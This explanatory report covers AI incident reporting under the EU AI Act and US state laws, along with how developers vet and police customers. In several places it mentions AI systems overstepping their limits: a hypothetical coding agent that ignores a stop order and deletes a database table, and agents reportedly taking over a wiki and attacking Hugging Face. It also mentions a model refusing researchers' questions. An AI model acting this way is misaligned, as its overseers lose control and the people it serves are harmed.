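The bank can switch the tool off at once, but nobody should try to repair it yet. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. The European Commission's draft guidance, summarised in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), gives examples such as replacing a component, overwriting a dataset or editing log files. The rule applies to the provider, but the bank would be wise to follow it too, because an engineer who removes postcodes from the input could make it impossible to show later what effect they had.

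### Whom the bank must tell

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. For a credit tool used by a regulated bank, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the bank takes over the provider's reporting duties.

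The bank must first decide whether it has found a serious incident. The definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, but the draft guidance limits these to serious violations that affect many people. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people because of their name or neighbourhood. The bank's lawyers might argue that the example doesn't fit because the bank's tool marks applicants down without excluding them entirely, but that argument would be weak if enough applicants were refused.

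The duty would still apply to the bank even if a loan officer made every decision. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the Commission considers an indirect causal link sufficient and gives the example of a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment.

Even if the bank decides that the pattern isn't a serious incident, it may still have a separate duty to suspend the tool and report the risk, so it gains little by spending a week debating the definition.

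### The builder's report

The builder must report the incident to the authority as soon as it has established that the tool probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the builder "or, where applicable, the deployer" became aware of the incident. The Act doesn't explain when the deployer's awareness counts. On a strict reading, a bank that waits ten days before telling the builder leaves it only five days to report.

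The limit falls to ten days if someone has died, and to two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. To meet these limits, the provider may send an incomplete report and add the rest later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. A provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

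The Omnibus did not change these deadlines. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act, it did not postpone Article 73 either, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so it has very little to apply to until the rules for those systems start.

The Omnibus changed who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a company that develops both the model and the high-risk system built on it generally reports to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. If Anthropic sold a recruitment tool based on Claude, it would report to the AI Office. The bank's credit tool combines one company's model with another's software, so the report on it goes to the national supervisor.

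The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on these reports by August 2025. The Commission published the draft that September and took comments until November, when it still listed the guidance as in preparation. No final version seems to have appeared since, so the 24-hour limits could still change. Spain's AI authority has published its own guide, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

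*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) also criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes each incident, which is a problem for deployers with several AI systems. Suppose the bank's coding agent had rewritten the software that feeds addresses to the credit tool. The discrimination might come from the agent's change, the tool or both together, and each company could wait for another to establish the cause before reporting.

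### What to put in the report

The Commission's draft form is long and asks, for example, about reports the company has made under other laws. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that it has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which is odd because the procedure allows incomplete reports. Companies may group several similar incidents in one report if they file it by the deadline for the earliest incident, so the bank and the builder don't have to file a separate report for every applicant.

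An authority needs to know who was harmed and what the companies are doing about it, while an engineer at the developer needs enough detail to make the model repeat the mistake. The bank usually can't send real loan files, but it could invent pairs of applications that differ only in the address. If the tool recommends approving one and refusing the other, the builder can run the same pair, and so can the developer if the builder includes the instructions it gave the model. All three can run the pair again once there is a correction.

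Incidents involving agents are harder to report on because an agent's actions depend on everything it reads during a task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, 2025) proposes a method that distinguishes three kinds of cause: those in the system itself (such as its training data), those in its surroundings (such as a prompt injection), and cognitive ones (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell these apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system or access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

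If a bank's coding agent deletes a database table after a programmer told it to stop, the log should show whether the stop command reached the model. The bank's software may have failed to deliver it, in which case the developer has nothing to correct. If the model received the command, the developer needs to see what it wrote next and which permissions it had. A report containing only "the agent ignored an instruction" won't help the developer find the cause.

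Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases generally lack this material because it is sensitive, so they recommend that developers and deployers keep it and give it to investigators on request. That would suit a bank better than publication, but the arrangement would still need rules on who counts as an investigator.

### Where the report can stop

Even if the bank and the builder have both done everything the AI Act requires by the second week, the model's developer may still not know about the incident, because neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell the developer.

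The builder might not want to report the incident to the developer. It can probably reduce the discrimination by changing the tool's instructions or hiding the address from the model, which is quicker than waiting for a new model. Once the tool works again, nobody has a pressing reason to reopen the matter. A report could also reveal that the builder never ensured the proper human review that the usage policy requires, and the builder's contract with the bank may forbid it from sharing what it knows.

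The builder's correction protects applicants at every bank that uses its tool, but not people who apply through another builder's tool that uses the same model. If the model treats certain addresses as a sign of risk, only the developer can correct this for all applicants.

The authority might pass the information to the model's developer, but only indirectly. If it can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. If the authority is satisfied with the builder's correction, it would not need to ask.

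The bank can use its contract with the builder to close this gap. It could require the builder to name the model, forward any finding that may concern the model to the developer within a fixed number of days, and send the bank the developer's case number. It could also reserve the right to contact the developer itself, in case the builder doesn't.

### What the developer owes in return

Developers' standard terms promise little to a customer that reports a fault. At a minimum, the developer should confirm that it received the report and ask for any missing evidence before the customer's logs expire. It should also search its other records for similar cases. If it finds any, it should tell the customer, since they would show that the cause isn't in the customer's own software.

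The developer should then tell the builder whether it will change the model, which version will contain the change, and what customers should do until then. The AI Act partly supports builders here by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them up-to-date information about the models' capabilities and limitations. A confirmed tendency to mark down certain addresses would surely belong in that information.

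OpenAI has begun to publish some of its own findings, releasing a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models and six reports on 16 September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare intrusion wasn't among them. Cases that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. OpenAI has good security reasons to delay the details, but these are also the cases other customers would most want to hear about.

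After the model is corrected, the builder has to install the new version, and the bank has to rerun the paired applications before it switches the tool back on. In the following months, the bank should keep comparing recommendations by district, in case the correction worked only on the examples in the incident report.

### The separate duty on developers of the largest models

The AI Act does require some developers to report incidents themselves. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. This duty applies whether or not the use was high-risk, so it can cover a coding agent. The Omnibus didn't postpone it.

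The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models gives developers that sign it two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. They must then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They also agree to help downstream companies and users report incidents.

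A developer might worry that a report would look like a confession. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Code expressly says a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". He also notes that signatories must consider near misses when they reassess their risks, although the Act never mentions near misses. His main example is a report that OpenAI filed after its agents took over a disused German wiki. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so the event didn't obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident.

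OpenAI also told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny when it made these reports, and a developer with a less publicised problem might read the definition more narrowly.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, some of which covered how developers monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But Article 55 can't make a developer report an incident it never hears about, for example if the bank doesn't tell Anthropic that an agent deleted a table.

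### State laws in the United States

American state laws on the largest models also put the duty to report on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois also took up legislation on frontier models in 2026, and its current text may set a reporting deadline.

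California's narrow definition of a critical incident covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. It wouldn't cover a discriminatory credit tool or a deleted database table. California lets members of the public report critical incidents, but neither its law nor New York's requires a deployer to tell the developer anything.

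| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider, then distributor and authority | Immediately; 24 hours in the draft guidance |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority, or in some cases the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
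| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office | 2 to 15 days for the first report |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developer of frontier models | State office for AI | 72 hours |

### Voluntary channels

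Reporting is therefore optional for most faults in the bank's coding agent. The programmer can press a feedback button, write to customer support or email the developer's safety team. The button takes seconds to use, but it may send the developer the whole session, including source code that the bank chose zero data retention to protect. If the bank bans the button for this reason, it should give programmers another way to report.

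Support staff may also treat the incident as a technical fault and advise the programmer to restart the agent. Software security has a better-developed system, in which researchers report weaknesses privately and companies fix them before the details become public. Many AI developers run such programmes, but they mainly cover security flaws, and an agent that disobeys an honest user doesn't clearly count as one.

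In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues propose extending the system. They want standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, and disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also propose shared infrastructure to distribute reports to everyone affected, because a flaw in one company's model often appears in others.

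These proposals are mainly meant for outside researchers. A bank needs legal protection for testing less than they do, but it would benefit from a standard form, which its security team could fill in the same way for Claude and GPT. Shared infrastructure could help even more with the credit tool, because the bank could send its finding to a coordinator that knows which developers to contact, without having to find out which model the tool's builder used.

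Making reports easier to send would also bring in more bad ones. A programmer who gave the agent a confusing instruction may believe that it disobeyed him. If a developer gets hundreds of such reports for each real fault, its staff face the same problem as the bank's alert reviewers. Requiring a session log with each report would exclude many of the weak ones, but it would also exclude reports from customers who didn't keep logs.

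According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, individuals and companies can also use the AI Office's complaint tool to report alleged infringements by providers that the office supervises. But a model can misbehave without its developer having broken the law, so complaining to the office is a poor substitute for telling the developer.

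### What happened with medical devices

Hospitals have faced a similar problem for decades. They see how a pacemaker or infusion pump affects patients, but only the manufacturer can redesign it.

In the 1980s, American manufacturers had to report serious device problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but hospitals had no federal duty to do so. In *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986), the US General Accounting Office found that the FDA heard of less than 1% of the device problems that occurred in hospitals. The more serious a problem was, the less likely it was to be reported. Manufacturers may have heard of more problems than the FDA did.

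In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. Hospitals now have ten working days to notify the manufacturer and, if someone died, the FDA as well. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but manufacturers must report those that could cause serious harm if they happened again.

The duty to report didn't solve the problem. In 2016, the FDA said that some of the 17 hospitals it had inspected had failed to send required reports of deaths or serious injuries. Some lacked adequate reporting procedures, and staff often didn't know the rules. The agency believed these hospitals weren't unusual.

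Sometimes nobody recognised that there was anything to report. From the 1990s, surgeons used power morcellators to cut tissue into pieces that they could remove through a small incision. The devices could spread an undetected cancer, but the FDA received no reports of this until December 2013, according to a 2017 review by the Government Accountability Office. A doctor whose patient's cancer spread after surgery could easily have blamed the disease, much as a loan officer could blame an applicant's finances when a credit tool wrongly refuses a loan.

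Banks may do better than these hospitals at reporting incidents, because much of the evidence about a model is already in digital logs. But the hospitals had the advantages of a specific legal duty to report, a known manufacturer whose name was on the device, and patients whose injuries were often visible. A bank has no such duty to report a fault in its coding agent, and if it bought its credit tool, it may not know who trained the model.

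### How many events reach the developer

Losses at each step of the monitoring chain compound, so several moderate losses can produce a large one. Suppose the bank records 90% of harmful events and examines half of those. Reviewers recognise 60% of the harmful events they examine, and the bank reports 30% of the recognised events to the developer. The developer then receives reports of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 8%, of all harmful events. These values are assumptions, since nobody has measured the whole chain.

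Out of 100 events, 10 leave no record, 45 leave a record that nobody examines, and reviewers misjudge another 18. The bank knows about the remaining 27 and reports 8 of them.

| Step | Assumed value | Events reaching the developer if the value rises by 0.1 | If the step worked perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Examined | 0.5 | 9.7 | 16.2 |
| Recognised | 0.6 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
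| Reported | 0.3 | 10.8 | 27.0 |

Improving reporting helps most, even though more events are lost at the examination stage than anywhere else. Raising the reporting rate by ten percentage points brings the developer almost three more events per 100, compared with fewer than two for the same increase at any other step. The reporting rate is lower than the rate at any other step, so a ten-point increase is proportionally larger.

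Reporting is probably also the cheapest step to improve. The developer would receive about 16 of every 100 events if the bank doubled either the share of records it examines or the share of recognised events it reports. Examining more records might require twice as many reviewers, while reporting more events might need only a short form, a named contact at the developer and permission to use them. Reporting would be harder to improve if the bank stays silent because it fears a fine or the loss of its account.

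The result depends on the assumed values. A small firm that examines only 5% of its records would gain most from examining more, since it can't report what it hasn't found. The average also hides differences between types of event. The bank may report nearly every case where an outsider tricked its agent, but almost none where its own managers broke the usage policy.

If the bank reports through an application builder that forwards half of what it receives, the developer learns of four events in 100 instead of eight.

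These losses matter most for rare faults. In the earlier example, a model fault causes ten cases a month across a thousand customers. The developer would get about one report every five weeks, even without a builder in between. If it wanted five similar cases before investigating, it would wait about six months, or three months if customers reported 60% of the cases they recognised. Automatic alerts, such as those from Anthropic's and OpenAI's customer-held monitoring, could shorten the wait because they don't depend on anyone at the bank deciding to report.

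## Checking and enforcing what customers promised

A developer that leaves monitoring to a bank has the bank's promise to follow the usage policy and perhaps an occasional alert. If the developer can't read the bank's traffic, it needs other evidence that the bank is keeping its promise, and a way to respond if the bank breaks it.

### What a developer can check without reading the traffic

Before it gives a customer access, a developer can check who the customer is and what it plans to build. Much of this information is in company registers and ownership records. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Even when vetting establishes who owns a customer, it can't prove what the customer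 will do once it has access. For example, a bank that got access for a customer-service agent could connect the same account to a credit tool a month later.

A developer can also ask for an attestation, a signed statement that the customer meets some condition, such as a bank having a qualified person review every credit recommendation. This makes somebody at the bank find out whether the condition is met before signing, and a false statement gives the developer a clear reason to end the contract. But an attestation doesn't prove that the condition is met, because even an honest signatory can be wrong. American defence contractors faced this problem in 2026, when they received requests to certify that they didn't use Anthropic's products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* raises the case of a contractor whose staff use another company's software that has Claude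 built in. The contractor might not know this.

If the contract includes an audit right, the developer or an independent auditor can inspect the customer's records. The auditor can test whether the logs are complete without showing the developer any content. For example, if the developer billed the bank for 100,000 requests in March but the bank's log contains only 80,000, the bank has to explain why a fifth are missing. A complete log doesn't show that anyone read it, so the auditor should also check how quickly reviewers closed alerts and what reasons they gave.

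Who chooses and pays an auditor can affect how truthfully the auditor reports. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less. If a bank chose and paid a consultancy to audit its monitoring of an AI model, the consultancy would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors whom the plants paid.

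The developer can use a test account to try the customer's finished product as an end user would. It could ask the bank's website agent which fund to buy, or test the credit tool with pairs of invented applications that differ only in the address. A bad answer would prove that the product can fail, but a good one is much weaker evidence that it works, because the customer may recognise the account and treat it differently. Test accounts also can't show what the bank's own programmers do with a coding agent.

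If the developer uses its contractual right to request information, it gets only what the customer chooses to disclose, but it can compare the answer with metadata, such as the time and number of requests. If a bank says it uses the model only to chat with customers, but most requests arrive together at two in the morning, the developer has good reason to ask again.

The bank's response to a warning may be informative, though the warning itself doesn't prove anything about what has already happened. If the alerts stop the following week, the bank has probably acted on them, or the person responsible has moved to another account. Once warned, the bank also can't claim that it didn't know.

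A developer can suspend an account on evidence that would not satisfy a court. This helps a developer that sees little of how customers use its models, but it is hard on customers who have done nothing wrong. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. These figures don't separate businesses from consumers.

Suspending a single user or feature would do less damage, if the developer can tell which one is responsible. The developer can't suspend anything when a customer runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

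### The toy bear

In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore company that sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma. CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reports that the bear cost $99 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* reports that when testers at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, talked to the bear, it told them where to find knives, pills and matches and discussed sexual fetishes.

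OpenAI said that it had suspended the developer "for violating our policies", in a statement quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). It acted after PIRG reported its findings. FoloToy's chief executive told CNN that the company had withdrawn all its AI toys and begun an internal safety audit. Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare* reports that the bear later went back on sale, with what FoloToy described as new safeguards and better filters.

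Unless FoloToy had zero data retention, OpenAI could have read these conversations itself. But an explanation of how to light a match is harmless if the user is an adult, and the text alone may not show that the user is four years old. FoloToy knew that its users were children. OpenAI could have learned this by asking what the product was, and could have bought one to test. This missing safeguard was inexpensive and didn't require access to anyone's logs.

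### The Israeli military unit

Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) reported on a review of its work for Israel's defence ministry. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds.

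On 6 August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a new review nine days later. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the article and had disabled certain storage and AI services.

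Microsoft did this without opening any of the ministry's content. It examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft presumably already had many of these records in May, but a large storage bill looks suspicious only to someone who has some idea what the customer is storing. Smith acknowledged this when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

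The suspension may have achieved little. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology* quotes the Guardian's later report, which says that the unit appeared to have moved the data within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft withdrew its services seven weeks after the first article. To prevent the move, it would have had to act on the newspaper's word alone.

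Outsiders noticed the violations first in both cases. The toy testers used the product, and the journalists found people who knew about the surveillance. Public cases are a biased sample, since newspapers rarely hear about violations that a company catches quietly, and Anthropic's ban figures suggest there are many such violations. But most of those bans probably rest on content or behaviour that the developer could examine. A developer that has given up this access will depend more on consumer groups, journalists and employees who speak up.

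### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the rules should be; nobody had discovered a violation. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that neither use had ever been in its contracts. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use".

When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In March it ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

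Anthropic could hardly have enforced its two restrictions by monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports that the company told a court it has no visibility into its models, and no way to shut them down, once the Pentagon has deployed them. It had to rely on the contract and on how it had trained Claude to behave.

Training a model to refuse certain tasks works even when the developer can't see how the model is used. But the model has only the text it is given, which may not show whether an analysis of phone records is lawful foreign intelligence or surveillance of Americans. A refusal can also come at a bad time for the customer, and the Pentagon argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a mission. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026),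 the government showed the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Anthropic's statement about the operation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim in February that the company had never objected to particular operations, unless the statement came after his claim.

The courts have disagreed about the result, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of its two designations, finding that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes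 the majority's view that the question under this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed this request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The Washington ruling could also affect developers' ability to suspend customers. National Law Review argues that, under the majority's reasoning, the government could treat a software supplier as a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A developer that sells to the Pentagon might then have to choose between keeping the contract and keeping the power to enforce its policy. The dissenting judge warned that the government could use the ruling against any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones.

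A bank can't declare Anthropic a security risk, but it can take its business to OpenAI. Anthropic may therefore be slower to suspend a large bank than a small toy company.

### New York City's hiring law

Each of these three disputes involved a customer important or notorious enough to attract attention. New York City offers better evidence of what thousands of ordinary organisations do when a rule covers them all and hardly anybody checks. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

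Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search as job seekers would for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Across 391 employers, they verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

The others didn't necessarily break the law. Each employer decides whether its tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so two employers using the same tool could reach different conclusions, and nobody outside can easily check their judgement. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply. The researchers call this situation *null compliance*, in which a missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, has never heard of the law or is hiding a bad result.

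The published results were suspiciously good. Auditors calculate the ratio between the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, and under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

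That may have been a sensible choice. The city's law doesn't forbid biased tools, but federal law does, so a bad audit gives a rejected candidate evidence for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines for not publishing can't exceed $547,500 a year, which may be much less than the cost of losing such a case.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students searched only a few months after the law took effect. More audits have appeared since. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 public audits they knew of up to early November 2024. They had great difficulty finding the documents and extracting information from them.

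New York's state comptroller then audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. He called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A newsletter from his office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the city's agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026) reports that the city had flagged one problem in a group of 32 companies, while the state's auditors flagged at least 17. This is a second-hand summary, but it is consistent with the audit's overall verdict. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

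### How far this applies to monitoring

Local Law 144 mainly requires employers to disclose information, but it resembles a duty to monitor in some ways. Employers have to measure what their tools do, and they know more about this than anyone who might check. They also decide whether the law covers them, much as a developer under the AI Act first assesses whether its own tool is high-risk.

A monitoring duty is harder to check than compliance with Local Law 144. Anybody can see that a report is missing from a website, but only somebody inside the bank can see whether anyone is reading the logs. Monitoring is also continuous, while Local Law 144 requires one audit a year, so a bank could be monitoring in January and have stopped by June. Since so few employers visibly complied with Local Law 144, even though outsiders could check, a developer shouldn't assume that its customers are monitoring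 as they promised.

On the other hand, a developer has some advantages over New York City. It has a list of its direct customers, so it knows who should have answered, and it can cut off those who don't. Customers can also report to it in private, which is less risky than publishing the same findings where rejected applicants' lawyers can read them. If a developer asked each large customer to report briefly each year on how many sessions it had examined and what it had found, it would at least learn which customers couldn't answer. But its list wouldn't include the customers of application builders, so the request wouldn't reach a bank that had bought its credit tool from one.

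An auditor can't solve all of this either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Wright and colleagues add that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's software and training data. An auditor hired by the bank to examine its credit tool would have the same difficulty getting access from the builder.

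### Who should bear the duty

Scholars disagree about whether deployers should have these duties. One argument comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a founding work in the economic analysis of law. It favours placing the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to do so. On this view, a bank should bear the cost of a programmer's misuse because it can revoke his access in a minute, while the developer should bear the cost of the model's faults because it can correct the model once for every customer.

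Cloud companies divide security in a similar way. AWS protects its buildings, machines and basic software, while customers protect their own passwords and access settings. This works reasonably well because investigators can usually tell after a break-in which side failed. That is harder to tell with a model, because its behaviour depends on the developer's training, the builder's instructions and whatever document it has just read.

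OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, divides responsibility for agents among three roles. The model developer trains the model, the "system deployer" builds and operates a system around it, and the user gives the system its task. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one human party should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The paper's roles don't quite match the AI Act's. For the credit tool, the application builder would be the "system deployer" and the bank would be closer to a user, so assigning monitoring to "the deployer" means something different in the paper than in the Act.

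Critics doubt that such divisions work in practice. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. The bank can see the builder but perhaps not the developer. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 people who work on AI and found that many regarded ethical problems as belonging to somebody else's part of the system. Engineers divide software into modules so that they don't have to understand all of it, and Widder and Nafus argue that this also encourages people to divide up responsibility until nobody feels responsible.

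Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) makes a different objection. She studied accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 and found that blame tends to fall on the human operator nearest the failure, even when that person had little control over the automated system. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

These views can be compared on two cases: an agent that ignores an order to stop and deletes a table, and a programmer who uses the agent to steal customer data.

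| View | The agent ignores the order to stop | The programmer steals data |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest avoider | The developer corrects the model; the bank limits what the agent can delete | The bank |
| Cloud-style division | The developer answers for the model and the bank for its settings, but they may dispute the cause | The bank |
| OpenAI's three roles | The developer trains the agent to stop; the system's operator provides a working stop control; the user supervises | The programmer, with monitoring by the system's operator |
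| Cobbe, Veale and Singh | No company can see enough to establish the cause | A smaller problem, because the bank can see its own employee |
| Widder and Nafus | Each team assumes that the fault belongs to another team | The agent's builder may leave detection entirely to the bank |
| Elish | The programmer who was supervising the agent gets the blame | The reviewer who missed the theft may get the blame |

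In the case of the dishonest programmer, the critics give little reason to move the duty away from the bank, which employs him, can investigate him and is one of his victims. But they do give a reason to check, before blaming the reviewer, whether she had the logs and the time to catch him.

The critics have a stronger case when the model is at fault. Here even the cheapest-avoider argument points to both the bank and the developer. The bank could have saved this table most cheaply by denying the agent permission to delete it, but the developer could most cheaply save the tables of its next thousand customers. It makes sense for both to bear part of the cost, because if only the bank has to pay, it will restrict the agent but the developer may never correct the model, and if only the developer has to pay, the bank has less reason to restrict the agent.

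Any division of duties should also give each party the evidence it needs to carry out its own. A bank that has to monitor the credit tool without the builder's logs has a responsibility it can't fulfil, which is close to the problem Elish describes.

None of these arguments settles what to do when the bank's own managers misuse the model. The bank could stop this more easily than anyone else, but its managers don't want to, so somebody outside the bank has to be responsible for detecting it.

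### What liability changes

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They can claim from the manufacturer and also from the maker of a defective component, who could be the developer of an AI model inside the product. Contracts can't take away this right, though the companies may agree among themselves who finally pays.

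The directive gives manufacturers reasons to keep monitoring their products after sale. They can be liable for defects that arise from later updates, or from missing security updates, as long as the product remains under their control. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. They can also presume a defect when a claimant faces excessive technical difficulty in proving one but shows that it is likely. A manufacturer that kept no logs would then struggle to prove that its product was not defective, so discarding records could lead to its having to pay damages.

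But the directive covers few of the harms that a bank's AI is likely to cause. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It therefore wouldn't cover the bank's deleted table. Nor would it cover an applicant whom the credit tool wrongly refused, because discrimination and purely financial losses aren't grounds for a claim by themselves. It could apply if a child had followed the toy bear's advice and burned herself.

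The directive is also aimed at manufacturers. If a bank only uses a tool, someone suing it under national law usually has to prove that the bank was at fault. Separate laws on discrimination and data protection also apply to the bank. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive that would have helped such claimants by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a deployer's failure to monitor a high-risk system had caused the harm. This would have given deployers a fairly direct financial reason to monitor, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

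### Why a customer may prefer not to look

Liability can also discourage monitoring, because a bank that examines its logs may create evidence against itself. Suppose its credit tool discriminates against applicants from one district, and there is a 10% chance that outsiders will ever find out. If they do, the bank will pay €10 million, or €20 million if it knew and said nothing. If it examines its logs, reports the problem and compensates people now, it will certainly pay €3 million.

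| What the bank does | Calculation | Expected cost |
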